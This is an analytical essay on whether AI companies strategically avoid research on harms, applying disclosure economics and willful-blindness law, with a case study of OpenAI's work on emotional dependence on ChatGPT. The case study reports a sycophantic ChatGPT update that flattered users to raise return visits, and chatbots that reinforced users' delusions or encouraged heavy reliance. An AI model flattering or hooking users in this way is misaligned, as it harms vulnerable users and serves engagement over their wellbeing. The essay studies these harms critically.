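The silent company has published no papers in any of these rows, so telling them apart takes evidence about whether the company looked, not a count of its papers. That evidence also matters more here than pessimism about the product. If half of the companies had looked, increasing the chance of a bad result from 40% to 60% would raise the chance that a silent company was hiding one only from 29% to 38%.

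Some companies, including Anthropic, have published findings against their own interest. If companies published half of their bad results, the 88% would fall only to 79%, as those that published would no longer count as silent.

Real results also vary in degree, so a company has to decide how bad a result must be to withhold it. Three years before Dye's paper appeared, Golding had worked out where companies would set that cutoff. On the scale from 0 to 100, his equations imply that if half of all companies don't know their product's quality, those that do will hide anything below about 41. If only 5% don't know, the cutoff drops to about 18. So evidence that companies have checked their products' quality may also make them publish more, if buyers pay attention to it.

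### How to find out whether a company looked

Golding points out that a company that falsely claims not to know will rarely be caught, since it can always say it never ran the test. But some decisions are hard to make without measuring. TikTok's 5% limit on how much its safety tools could reduce use would have been pointless unless the company measured the reduction. YouTube, however, seems never to have evaluated its screen-time reminders. Before the lawsuits, an outsider would have seen the same lack of published results from both companies.

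Job advertisements, former employees' descriptions of their work, and product changes that only make sense as a response to a finding can all show that a company has a team working on a subject. Regulators can also ask the company whether a study exists, which is narrower than asking what the study found and harder to refuse on privacy grounds.

When a company says it didn't look for a problem, the claim deserves some trust if it is embarrassing to make. OpenAI's admission that it had no specific deployment evaluations for sycophancy is more believable than a claim of ignorance that protects a company in court.

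Golding also suggests a way to catch false claims of ignorance. In his model, buyers discover a product's quality by using it. If products a seller labeled "quality unknown" turn out worse than average, the seller probably knew more than it admitted. An outsider could apply the same test to neglected topics. Suppose a company has published nothing on 20 topics, and independent researchers later study all of them. If the company never looked at any, about eight should turn out badly, at the usual rate of 40%. If it had a 95% chance of having looked at each topic and hid only the bad results, we would expect about 19. This test doesn't require a leak, but it takes years, and the topics must be similar enough for 40% to be a fair guess.

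### What if the company can choose not to look?

So far we have treated the chance that a company looked as fixed, but companies decide whether to look, and the law affects that decision. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their products and may or may not have to disclose the results. As Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, testing in that model is free, and sellers with no duty to disclose still test and publish everything. This is unraveling again, because buyers wouldn't believe that a seller had passed up a free test and would assume that a silent seller was hiding the result.

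A duty to disclose all results can discourage testing. If companies obey the law, one that reports nothing has no results to report. A company can therefore avoid the risk of bad news by not testing, and buyers have no reason to think worse of it than of any other untested seller. Dranove and Jin suggest that a drug company might do fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose every finding.

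Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion when tests cost money. Without a duty to disclose, a company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If it must disclose both, a test is worth less to it, so fewer companies pay for one.

Whether the public loses depends on how many companies stop testing. In the example with 100 companies, 50 studied the topic voluntarily and the public saw 30 results, all of them good. Under a duty to disclose, the public sees every result, so it gets fewer results only if fewer than 30 companies do studies. Even then, it would see some bad results, which it never did before. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. In their model, the choice makes no difference if companies must fully compensate everyone they harm, however careful they were, because buyers then needn't worry about the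 risk. Full compensation is hard to imagine for harms such as losing a skill.

The 2026 verdicts against Meta may discourage research much as a duty to disclose would, because a company that studies a harm can no longer count on keeping the results private.

Companies also tend to know something before they begin a study. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that this prior knowledge can undermine Shavell's earlier result that a duty to disclose gives sellers the right incentive to investigate. Shavell's model assumed that buyers and sellers start out equally informed, and the result no longer holds when sellers begin with better information, as they often do.

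An AI company reads its users' complaints long before it commissions a study, so a decision not to study a product can be evidence that the product is harmful. Suppose that 40 of 100 products are harmful, and that early complaints correctly indicate whether a product is harmful 80% of the time. The complaints will then look worrying for 32 of the harmful products and 12 of the harmless ones. If the companies that see worrying complaints all decide not to investigate, 32 of those 44 products (73%) are harmful.

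A *duty to test* addresses this problem by making it illegal for a company to stay ignorant. If all 100 companies had to study the topic and disclose the results, the public would learn about all 40 harmful products. Golding adds that compulsory testing gives companies a reason to improve their products, since buyers will see the improvement. But he finds that compulsory testing can make society worse off if the tests cost more than the improvement is worth.

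The law also has to specify the test. DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers who choose their own tests tend to choose pass-or-fail ones that are too easy to pass, and that a regulator can make the results more informative by raising the pass mark. A company required to test for dependence, for example, could comply by asking users after one week whether they felt addicted, and learn very little.

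### Innocent reasons for silence

The examples assume that companies publish all their good results, which they don't. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on unpublished safety work at AI companies, suggests that most of this work probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. It quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that most of the company's safety work isn't published. He had seen more focus on practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, than on theoretical ones. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research on existential risk does get published, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such work on several projects.

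To infer avoidance from a company's silence, an outsider must first infer that the company found a bad result, and then that it hid the result out of self-interest. Innocent reasons for publishing nothing weaken one inference or the other.

**Lack of time** weakens the first step, because it keeps good results out of print too. In the case where 95 of 100 companies studied the topic, suppose half of the 57 with good results never wrote them up. The silent group grows from 43 companies to about 71, and the chance that one of them is hiding a bad result falls from 88% to 53%. If no company published anything, the chance would be 38%, the same as before anyone checked for papers. An Anthropic researcher told the essay's author that teams there weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of publishing it. That is a believable reason for not publishing a full paper, but less so for a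 result that would fit into a blog post.

**Protecting secrets** has a similar effect, since good results can reveal a valuable method too. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But secrecy explains silence about methods better than silence about harm, because a company can publish the share of users who become dependent without revealing how it trained the model. The essay also raises the possibility that a company might hide a safety technique because it is too expensive to use and critics would ask why the company wasn't using it, which would be strategic avoidance.

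**Null results** can mean two things. A large study that looks for harm and finds none is good news for a company facing accusations, so we would expect the company to publish it. A study too small or too flawed to settle the question leaves the company about as ignorant as if it hadn't looked. If 15 of the 95 studies were inconclusive, only 80 companies would know anything, and the chance that a silent company was hiding a bad result would fall from 88% to 62%. But DeMarzo and colleagues point out that a seller with a bad result can claim to have got no result, and nobody can check.

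**The risk of helping attackers** weakens the second step instead. A company that discovers how to get around its model's safeguards has a bad result and a good reason to keep the details private. The strength of that reason depends on the subject. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, but think it safer to withhold some work on making models robust, because it could teach attackers how to defeat the defenses. Most attackers would have little use for figures on emotional dependence or lost skills, so the risk hardly justifies withholding those figures.

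The essay mentions two more reasons of this kind. Companies may hold back preliminary findings that could cause a false alarm, and some researchers worry that future models will learn to misbehave from training on studies of misbehaving models. The first reason should no longer apply once the company has checked its findings. The second applies to research on how models behave, but not to research on how they affect users.

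An outsider can check some of these explanations more easily than others:

| Reason for silence | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | Whether the company found time for favorable studies of similar size |
| Protecting secrets | Whether it also held back favorable results from the same method, or could have published the finding without the method |
| Inconclusive study | Whether it recorded a plan and sample size beforehand, and whether it tried again |
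| Avoiding help to attackers | Whether it warned a government or affected companies privately, and published once it had fixed the flaw |

Worry about attackers should leave the clearest traces of any reason for not publishing, because a company with that worry usually has somebody to warn. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't read what the companies share, but a recipient could confirm that a warning arrived. Lack of time leaves hardly any trace, so it is the hardest excuse to disprove.

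The essay suggests letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. Without revealing any findings, the auditors could report how many studies the company had finished on a topic, how many had good and bad results, and how many of each it had published. These counts would provide the comparison required for the private-research test.

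## Must anyone have decided to avoid the topic?

An auditor could find from counts of a company's results that it published the good ones and held back the bad ones, but could not tell from those counts whether anyone had planned it. Whether planning matters depends on what "strategic" means.

On the strictest view, avoidance requires a decision by someone with authority, such as an executive who rejects a study because of what it might find. This fits ordinary speech, since a strategy is something people adopt. It also means critics can't accuse a company merely because a gap in its research suits it. But it rewards vagueness, because a manager can leave a proposal unanswered for a year without making a decision anyone could point to, and a company that puts little in writing will look more innocent than one that keeps good records.

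On a looser view, a gap counts as strategic avoidance if it serves the company and the company knowingly leaves it uncorrected. If a shop's scales accidentally overcharge customers and the owner finds out but does nothing, few people would still call it an accident, especially if he once took only a day to repair scales that undercharged. This view makes it important to tell companies about their gaps and watch what they do. But every company has to leave most gaps alone, so a critic would need to show that the company filled other gaps that were just as expensive to fill but were costing it money.

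The third view is that intent doesn't matter, because a doctor whose patient can't stop talking to a chatbot is equally uninformed whether a lawyer blocked the research or nobody thought of it. This is true, but it concerns what the public knows, not why the company neglected the topic. A regulator still has to guess whether the company will help fill the gap, which depends partly on why the gap exists.

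Most of the tests treat drift as separate from avoidance, which means accepting the strict view. On the looser view, drift becomes avoidance once the company knows about the gap and could fill it at reasonable cost, but doesn't.

### How a gap forms without a decision

Bak-Coleman and colleagues trace the distortion of research to misaligned incentives and point out that it typically involves no fraud. They also accuse technology companies of willfully avoiding research on suspected harms. But incentives can also produce a gap in research through a series of ordinary choices, none of which concerns the neglected topic.

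**Hiring** is the first way a company's research can narrow without anyone deciding to avoid a topic. A company that needs better products recruits engineers, who propose the studies they know how to do. Strauss and colleagues report that corporate research teams have become tightly integrated with product teams, and this integration probably strengthens the effect.

Researchers are more likely to be promoted for work their company uses. A better training method can go into the next model, but a finding that some users are losing a skill may not be useful to any team.

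Deadlines can exclude slow research even if nobody decides to avoid the topic. According to Fortune, OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. That is too little time to study long-term dependence.

Legal review delays some papers more than others. A lawyer who asks more questions about a paper on harm than about one on speed is only doing their job. But if the paper on speed clears in two weeks and the paper on harm takes eight months, the harm paper's author may have moved on by then, and the model it describes may be obsolete.

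The pattern lasts because researchers learn which proposals pass and who gets into trouble. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the case of Timnit Gebru. They say Google fired her after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, while Google said she had resigned. Either way, thousands of employees can learn from one well-known dispute what is unwelcome.

These effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that research on dependence does 30% worse than research on accuracy at each of four stages:

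| Stage | Accuracy | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from staff with the right training | 100 | 70 |
| Ideas that staff turn into proposals | 80 | 39 |
| Proposals that managers approve | 40 | 14 |
| Papers that survive review | 36 | 9 |

The company publishes four times as many papers on accuracy as on dependence, although managers approved 50% of the proposals on accuracy and 35% of those on dependence. Staff who notice the difference may propose even fewer studies of dependence the next year. An investigator would find no decision to avoid the topic.

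A company could keep such counts itself to see where it loses the research. Under the looser view, it would then be responsible for how it responded.

Daniel Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI. He told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. People were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, by his account.

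Two departures in February 2026 also involved complaints about pressure. Tech Brew (2026) reports that an employee who left an AI company had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most." Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that ads wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers, but she feared that the business it was building would gradually weaken such promises.

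Drift still involves decisions. Somebody chose the launch date and turned OpenAI toward products. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that legally binding limits on speech have frustrated Google DeepMind staff in London, and somebody chose those limits too. These choices count as drift because nobody made them to keep a particular topic unstudied.

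Incentives can also cause harm by leading a company to make too little effort. Researchers in the Social Science One partnership waited almost two years for data from Meta, and the data they received were faulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find no indication that Meta intended the delay or the error. But Meta had little reason to supply the data quickly or correctly, and a company usually takes more care with data that its advertisers pay for.

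### When the law treats ignorance as knowledge

Courts have long dealt with people who arrange not to know things. The leading U.S. decision on this is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB. The fryer had no U.S. patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

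SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. By eight votes to one, the Court ruled that *willful blindness* counts as knowledge, and that it has two requirements:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact."

The Court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is not knowing about a risk one should have known about. It rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because that standard required neither a high probability nor any active effort to stay ignorant. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness isn't knowledge.

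An AI company might hear from users that its chatbot has made them dependent, and decline to study the problem.

The first requirement concerns what people at the company actually believe. If 2,000 of 100 million users complain, an executive may not know whether the chatbot made those users dependent or whether people who were already struggling used it more. An executive who is unsure doesn't meet the requirement, even if a careful analyst would have thought harm very likely. It also matters who holds the belief, because support staff may have read every complaint while the executive who turned down the study saw none.

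The second requirement is harder to apply. Never thinking of a study isn't an active effort to avoid knowledge, but rejecting one might be, depending on the reason. The Supreme Court cited an appeals court ruling that ignorance is deliberate if someone had facts suggesting that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". An executive who believes the complaints and rejects the study so that no record will exist comes close to this, while one who rejects it because the researchers are busy does not.

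Other steps are more clearly deliberate. The company might delete a question from a user survey, stop sorting complaints by type, or give an auditor incomplete facts, as Pentalpha did with its lawyer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report an allegation that Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children who use virtual reality. If true, that would be a deliberate step, though the first requirement would still need proof.

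| What happened at the company | Closest legal category |
|---|---|
| Staff received complaints and nobody connected them | Negligence, if the company should have known |
| Executives knew of a substantial risk and did nothing | Recklessness, if the risk was unjustified |
| Executives thought harm very likely and canceled a study to avoid confirming it | Willful blindness |
| Executives read the results and withheld them | Actual knowledge |

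The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Supreme Court had never before applied willful blindness to a civil patent case, and that the ruling could affect every federal criminal case that requires proof of knowledge. But many lawsuits don't require that proof. The Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube, for example, found them negligent. Whether the law requires someone to have decided to avoid a topic therefore depends on the claim.

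Strategic avoidance is also broader than willful blindness. A company that thinks there is a 30% chance of harm and cancels a study because it fears lawsuits is avoiding the topic on purpose. It isn't willfully blind, because that would require believing that harm is highly probable. Critics who can't prove willful blindness may therefore still be right about strategic avoidance.

### Can any test identify avoidance reliably?

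Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about dissent. Scientists who challenge a consensus sometimes improve it, but some, like those the tobacco industry paid, only obstruct it. In *The Fight against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that nobody has found criteria that reliably identify harmful dissent without also ruling out legitimate dissent.

Financial interest is a difficult criterion to use because, as Furman explains in her review of *The Fight against Doubt*, it would also exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel who had investments in alternative energy. Bad faith is also difficult to use, because scientists have many motives and outsiders can't readily judge them.

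Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner offer a more elaborate proposal, which identifies dissent as harmful when it meets four conditions together. Being wrong must have severe consequences, the research must violate accepted standards, it must favor producers over the public, and the two groups must bear different risks. De Melo-Martín and Intemann object that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS are clearly harmful dissenters, yet they work against the interests of drug companies. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, replies that this doesn't strictly refute the proposal, because Biddle and Leuschner never claimed that all harmful dissent meets the conditions. But he agrees that the proposal is less useful if it misses such a clear case.

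The tests for avoidance have some of the same weaknesses. The interest test resembles the criterion of financial interest. A company with a motive for silence can also have a good reason for it, just as Offit can have investments and still be right about vaccines. The private-research test often depends on judging motives, as the disputes about Meta's documents showed.

Miller thinks better criteria are possible, and one of his examples suggests a way to rely less on motive. An industry researcher fed ladybugs genetically modified corn, and after eight days almost all of them had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. Miller's rule forbids studies from using standards that their designers know are likely to rule out certain results. Critics could apply this to companies by asking whether a study was long enough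 to detect the harm. If it wasn't, it couldn't support a claim of safety, whatever the company's reason for choosing that length, though critics would need to know the reason to prove avoidance.

Elliott argues in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* that criteria for judging dissent work in egregious cases but leave many others unclear, such as the dispute over whether the chemical BPA is harmful at normal levels of exposure. He adds that they don't settle how to respond to the dissent they identify. Criteria for avoidance probably have similar limits. Avoidance is easy to identify when a company cancels a study after bad early results while continuing similar ones with good results, but harder when a company just publishes little on a new subject.

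How reliable a test must be depends on what people do with the result. Suppose that 30 of 100 neglected topics are cases of avoidance, and that a test flags 24 of them but also flags 21 of the other 70. Nearly half of the 45 flagged topics are false alarms. If regulators fined companies based on this test, they would wrongly fine them over 21 topics. If a foundation paid for independent studies of all 45 topics, the false alarms would do much less harm, because those topics were neglected too.

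Nash makes a related argument against de Melo-Martín and Intemann in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*. She argues that acting against problematic dissent can be reasonable given the probabilities, and that failing to act has its own dangers. The case for acting on imperfect evidence is stronger for avoidance than for dissent, because people can respond to avoidance by doing more research instead of discouraging someone's criticism.

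### Belief in catastrophic risk

Researchers who neglect present harms because they sincerely fear a catastrophe are neither specializing nor, in the strict sense, avoiding anything. There is good evidence that many are sincere. Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that a safety researcher who had left OpenAI called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble". People who give up jobs at a leading AI company over such a belief probably hold it sincerely.

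Critics reply that the belief is convenient for the companies. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about future catastrophe. He says this talk makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules for AI.

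This shows that the belief can be useful to the companies, not that it is false or insincere. Warning that a product might end civilization is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. So even this harsh critic's account is closer to the looser view of avoidance than to the strict one.

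Sincere researchers and self-interested executives can coexist. A company can hire people who already believe that the main danger lies in future models, much as the drug companies in Holman and Bruner's account funded honest cardiologists whose methods suited the companies. People can also absorb beliefs from their surroundings without noticing. Furman recalls that biologists influenced by sexist stereotypes described the egg as a passive recipient of sperm and overlooked its chemical activity. The description seemed plausible to them, and they were probably not consciously sexist. Someone who spends years among colleagues worried about extinction may likewise come to see loneliness or deskilling as a minor subject.

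The companies' choice of which dangers to disclose fits this too. Strauss and colleagues observe that the companies' occasional risk disclosures cover almost only malicious use and ignore commercial uses that could do as much harm. A company can discuss the real dangers of criminals and rogue models without questioning how it makes money from ordinary customers.

Two observations can help distinguish belief from avoidance. People who care mainly about catastrophe should neglect present-day topics whether or not the findings could damage their company, and they have no reason to obstruct outsiders who study those topics. Belief can explain what researchers choose to work on, but not why a manager would stop a colleague's finished study of the gender gap in ChatGPT use, as OpenAI's managers allegedly did.

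The staff losses that Kokotajlo described also complicate the critics' account. If research on catastrophic risk were mainly a useful distraction, OpenAI would have had reason to keep the people doing it. A critic could answer that executives need only warnings to distract people, and that warnings cost much less than research. But the losses suggest that commercial pressure can shrink work on catastrophic risk as well as work on present harms.

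### What depends on intent

Blame depends on intent. An executive who blocked a study to keep the public ignorant deserves more blame than one who never received the proposal, and courts are right to distinguish between them. Intent also affects which internal reforms will work. Hiring psychologists and rewarding them for unwelcome findings might close a research gap that developed unintentionally, but executives who want the gap can hire psychologists and still reject their proposals.

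Outsiders need access to data and independent funding to do their share of the research under specialization, or to do what the company won't under drift or avoidance. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), and 72% of the independent AI researchers considered developers' lack of transparency a major barrier. The coalition campaigns on this issue, so its members may be unusually dissatisfied, but inaccessible records obstruct outside research just as much when nobody intended them to.

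Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure facilities like those that hold U.S. census data, with independent boards deciding who may use them. They also point out that Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while federal grants for misinformation research totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's budget has nothing to do with harm, but 1% of it would exceed those four years of grants.

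The company's motives mainly affect how outsiders get the data. If nobody at the company minds what outsiders might find, a request and some money to prepare the records may be enough. Otherwise, a regulator will probably have to require access.

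## What do the tests show about emotional dependence on chatbots?

OpenAI's record on emotional dependence is long enough to apply all five tests, and the evidence is mixed. The company has published unflattering research on heavy ChatGPT use, while its product staff have worked to get people to return to the chatbot more often. Much of the public evidence about the company's internal decisions comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

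### The study by OpenAI and MIT

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a voice for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so some of its safety researchers worked with an MIT group that specialized in how people interact with computers.

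For one half of their work, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own records. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names, without anyone reading the conversations. They compared a random sample of people who used the new voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Across the two groups, 4,076 people answered survey questions about how they saw ChatGPT.

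Every sign was more common in power users' conversations, though only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 power users over three months. Most showed hardly any signs of emotional use, but for a few, the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use generally stayed level or fell over time, but it rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

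The other half was an experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave each person a text version, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine combinations. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, 981 finished. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, how much they socialized, whether they used the chatbot compulsively, and their *emotional dependence*, meaning how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it.

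The people who spent the most time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than the others, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their earlier answers. The relationship was modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in how much people socialized, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

The effect of the voices is harder to interpret. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with a voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, although the advantage faded with heavy use. But people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people with equal use won't show that harm.

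The experiment has other limits that matter for dependence:

- Participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so the experiment can't show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes. People who socialized less to begin with used ChatGPT slightly more.
- Every participant used a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but it might have fallen without ChatGPT, for example because of the holidays.
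- The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they missed any change in the first week.
- Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The top tenth contained about 98 people, or 11 for each of the nine combinations.

### What did OpenAI stand to lose?

The interest test gives a clear result on motive. By April 2025, ChatGPT's product team treated how often people returned as an important measure of success. That month, OpenAI tested possible updates on some users, who were more likely to come back daily to one version, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version flattered people too eagerly. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days.

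In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a newer and safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. If heavy use makes people dependent, the remedy of having them use ChatGPT less would lower the number of daily users, which Turley's staff were trying to raise.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, and it could lose all of them without much effect on its income. But the qualities that make them attached, such as warmth and a good memory, also bring many other people back, so the company may be unable to protect these users without making ChatGPT less appealing to everyone else.

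Research on dependence could also help people suing OpenAI. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. 404 Media describes a suit over the suicide of Austin Gordon, to whom ChatGPT had written "Keep coming back here when you need." OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court had combined a number of such cases and that lawyers planned to file more. In June 2026, Fortune reported that several states were investigating possible harm to users while OpenAI prepared to go public.

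OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits would rise whether people found ChatGPT useful or couldn't stop using it, so the company needs another measure to tell the difference.

OpenAI has also accepted some commercial cost. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less ready to validate whatever users said, and some complained that they had lost a friend. Two months later, the company let customers choose a friendlier personality again. So OpenAI has a strong motive to avoid the subject, but it hasn't been silent. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on chatbot addiction up to March 2025, the month the MIT project's findings appeared.

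### What can outsiders learn from the data?

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
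| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* was among the articles that converted these percentages into millions of people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the total at roughly three million, which is about the sum of the three rows. But OpenAI warned that some people show more than one sign, so the number of different people must be lower.

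The estimates also depend heavily on how often the software makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are dependent. The software detects 80 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, or about 100 people. It would report about 180 dependent users, most of them wrongly. If it wrongly flagged only one in 2,000, it would report about 130. OpenAI explained this problem and cautioned that its estimates might change substantially, but the announcement didn't include the error rates outsiders would need to correct them.

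Research on dependence most lacks data on how long it lasts. A weekly figure of 1.2 million could mean that the same 1.2 million people are attached to ChatGPT all year, which would suggest lasting dependence among a few. If different people show signs each week, about 62 million would do so over a year, which would suggest brief attachment among many. OpenAI could find out which is happening, because it has already followed 6,000 power users for three months without reading their conversations.

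OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. This figure measures how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's guidelines, which include encouraging relationships with real people. It doesn't measure whether users became less dependent.

OpenAI gave outsiders a useful tool when it released the instructions its software used to find emotional signs in the MIT project. Anyone can apply them to conversations they already have, but conversations are hard to get. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, obtained more than a million words of chats from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users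 and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of more users' chats, in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusions. Collections like these show how conversations go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens.

Outsiders can also test ChatGPT without any user data. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found in October 2026 that the version for teenagers failed in five key areas. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use around the same time, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). This provides some information about a group the company had left out of its usage tables, but a tester posing as a teenager still can't find out how real teenagers change over a year.

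OpenAI would probably cite privacy if asked for more data. Phang and colleagues also believe the company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them choose whether to take part. The need for consent is a good reason not to experiment on people secretly, but it doesn't justify refusing a study of volunteers. On this topic, OpenAI has released totals and tools but not what outsiders most need. The data test therefore favors avoidance or drift over specialization, though there is no public record of OpenAI refusing a well-designed request.

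### Does OpenAI pay for research on dependence?

The MIT project resembles specialization more closely than anything else in OpenAI's record. OpenAI analyzed data that only it had, while MIT supplied expertise that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI and MIT also registered their research questions before the experiment, which made it harder to quietly drop an unwelcome one. But the project was a collaboration rather than independent work, and four of each paper's 11 authors worked for OpenAI.

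OpenAI later gave grants to people outside the company. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million, about a quarter of what OpenAI later gave to the British alignment fund. The program received more than 1,000 applications, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it had notified the successful applicants and was looking for ways to expand the program.

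OpenAI limited its grants to $100,000 per project. That wouldn't cover another experiment like the one with MIT, which paid participants $100 each for finishing. Paying 981 people would cost $98,100, leaving $1,900 for everything else. The call for proposals also didn't mention access to ChatGPT's records. An applicant could study a smaller group or interview people, but would have trouble following enough heavy users to learn what happens to them.

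A panel inside OpenAI chose the projects. The call for proposals invited research on risks as well as benefits, so a critical proposal was eligible. But its examples included slang that safety software might miss and how symptoms of mental illness appear in different cultures. Research on these topics helps ChatGPT recognize people in distress without examining whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress. A critic would need to check which winning projects examine that contribution to judge how strongly the grants count as evidence against avoidance.

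### Did research stop when the lawsuits began?

It didn't. OpenAI started its first study before the wrongful-death lawsuits, and it published more on the subject after them.

| Date | Product or legal event | Research and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May–November 2024 | OpenAI introduces the new voice mode | It begins the study with MIT |
| March–April 2025 | Users send executives strange emails; OpenAI releases and withdraws the flattering update | The findings about heavy users appear |
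| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sue | OpenAI admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| October 2025 | Turley calls for more daily users | OpenAI publishes its crisis estimates |
| December 2025 | | It announces the mental health grants |
| February 2026 | A court has combined the California cases | It describes new tests that simulate long conversations |

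A company avoiding the topic would be expected to do less research once findings became more dangerous to it, so this sequence counts against avoidance. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". The timing suggests that public pressure drew out more information rather than suppressing it.

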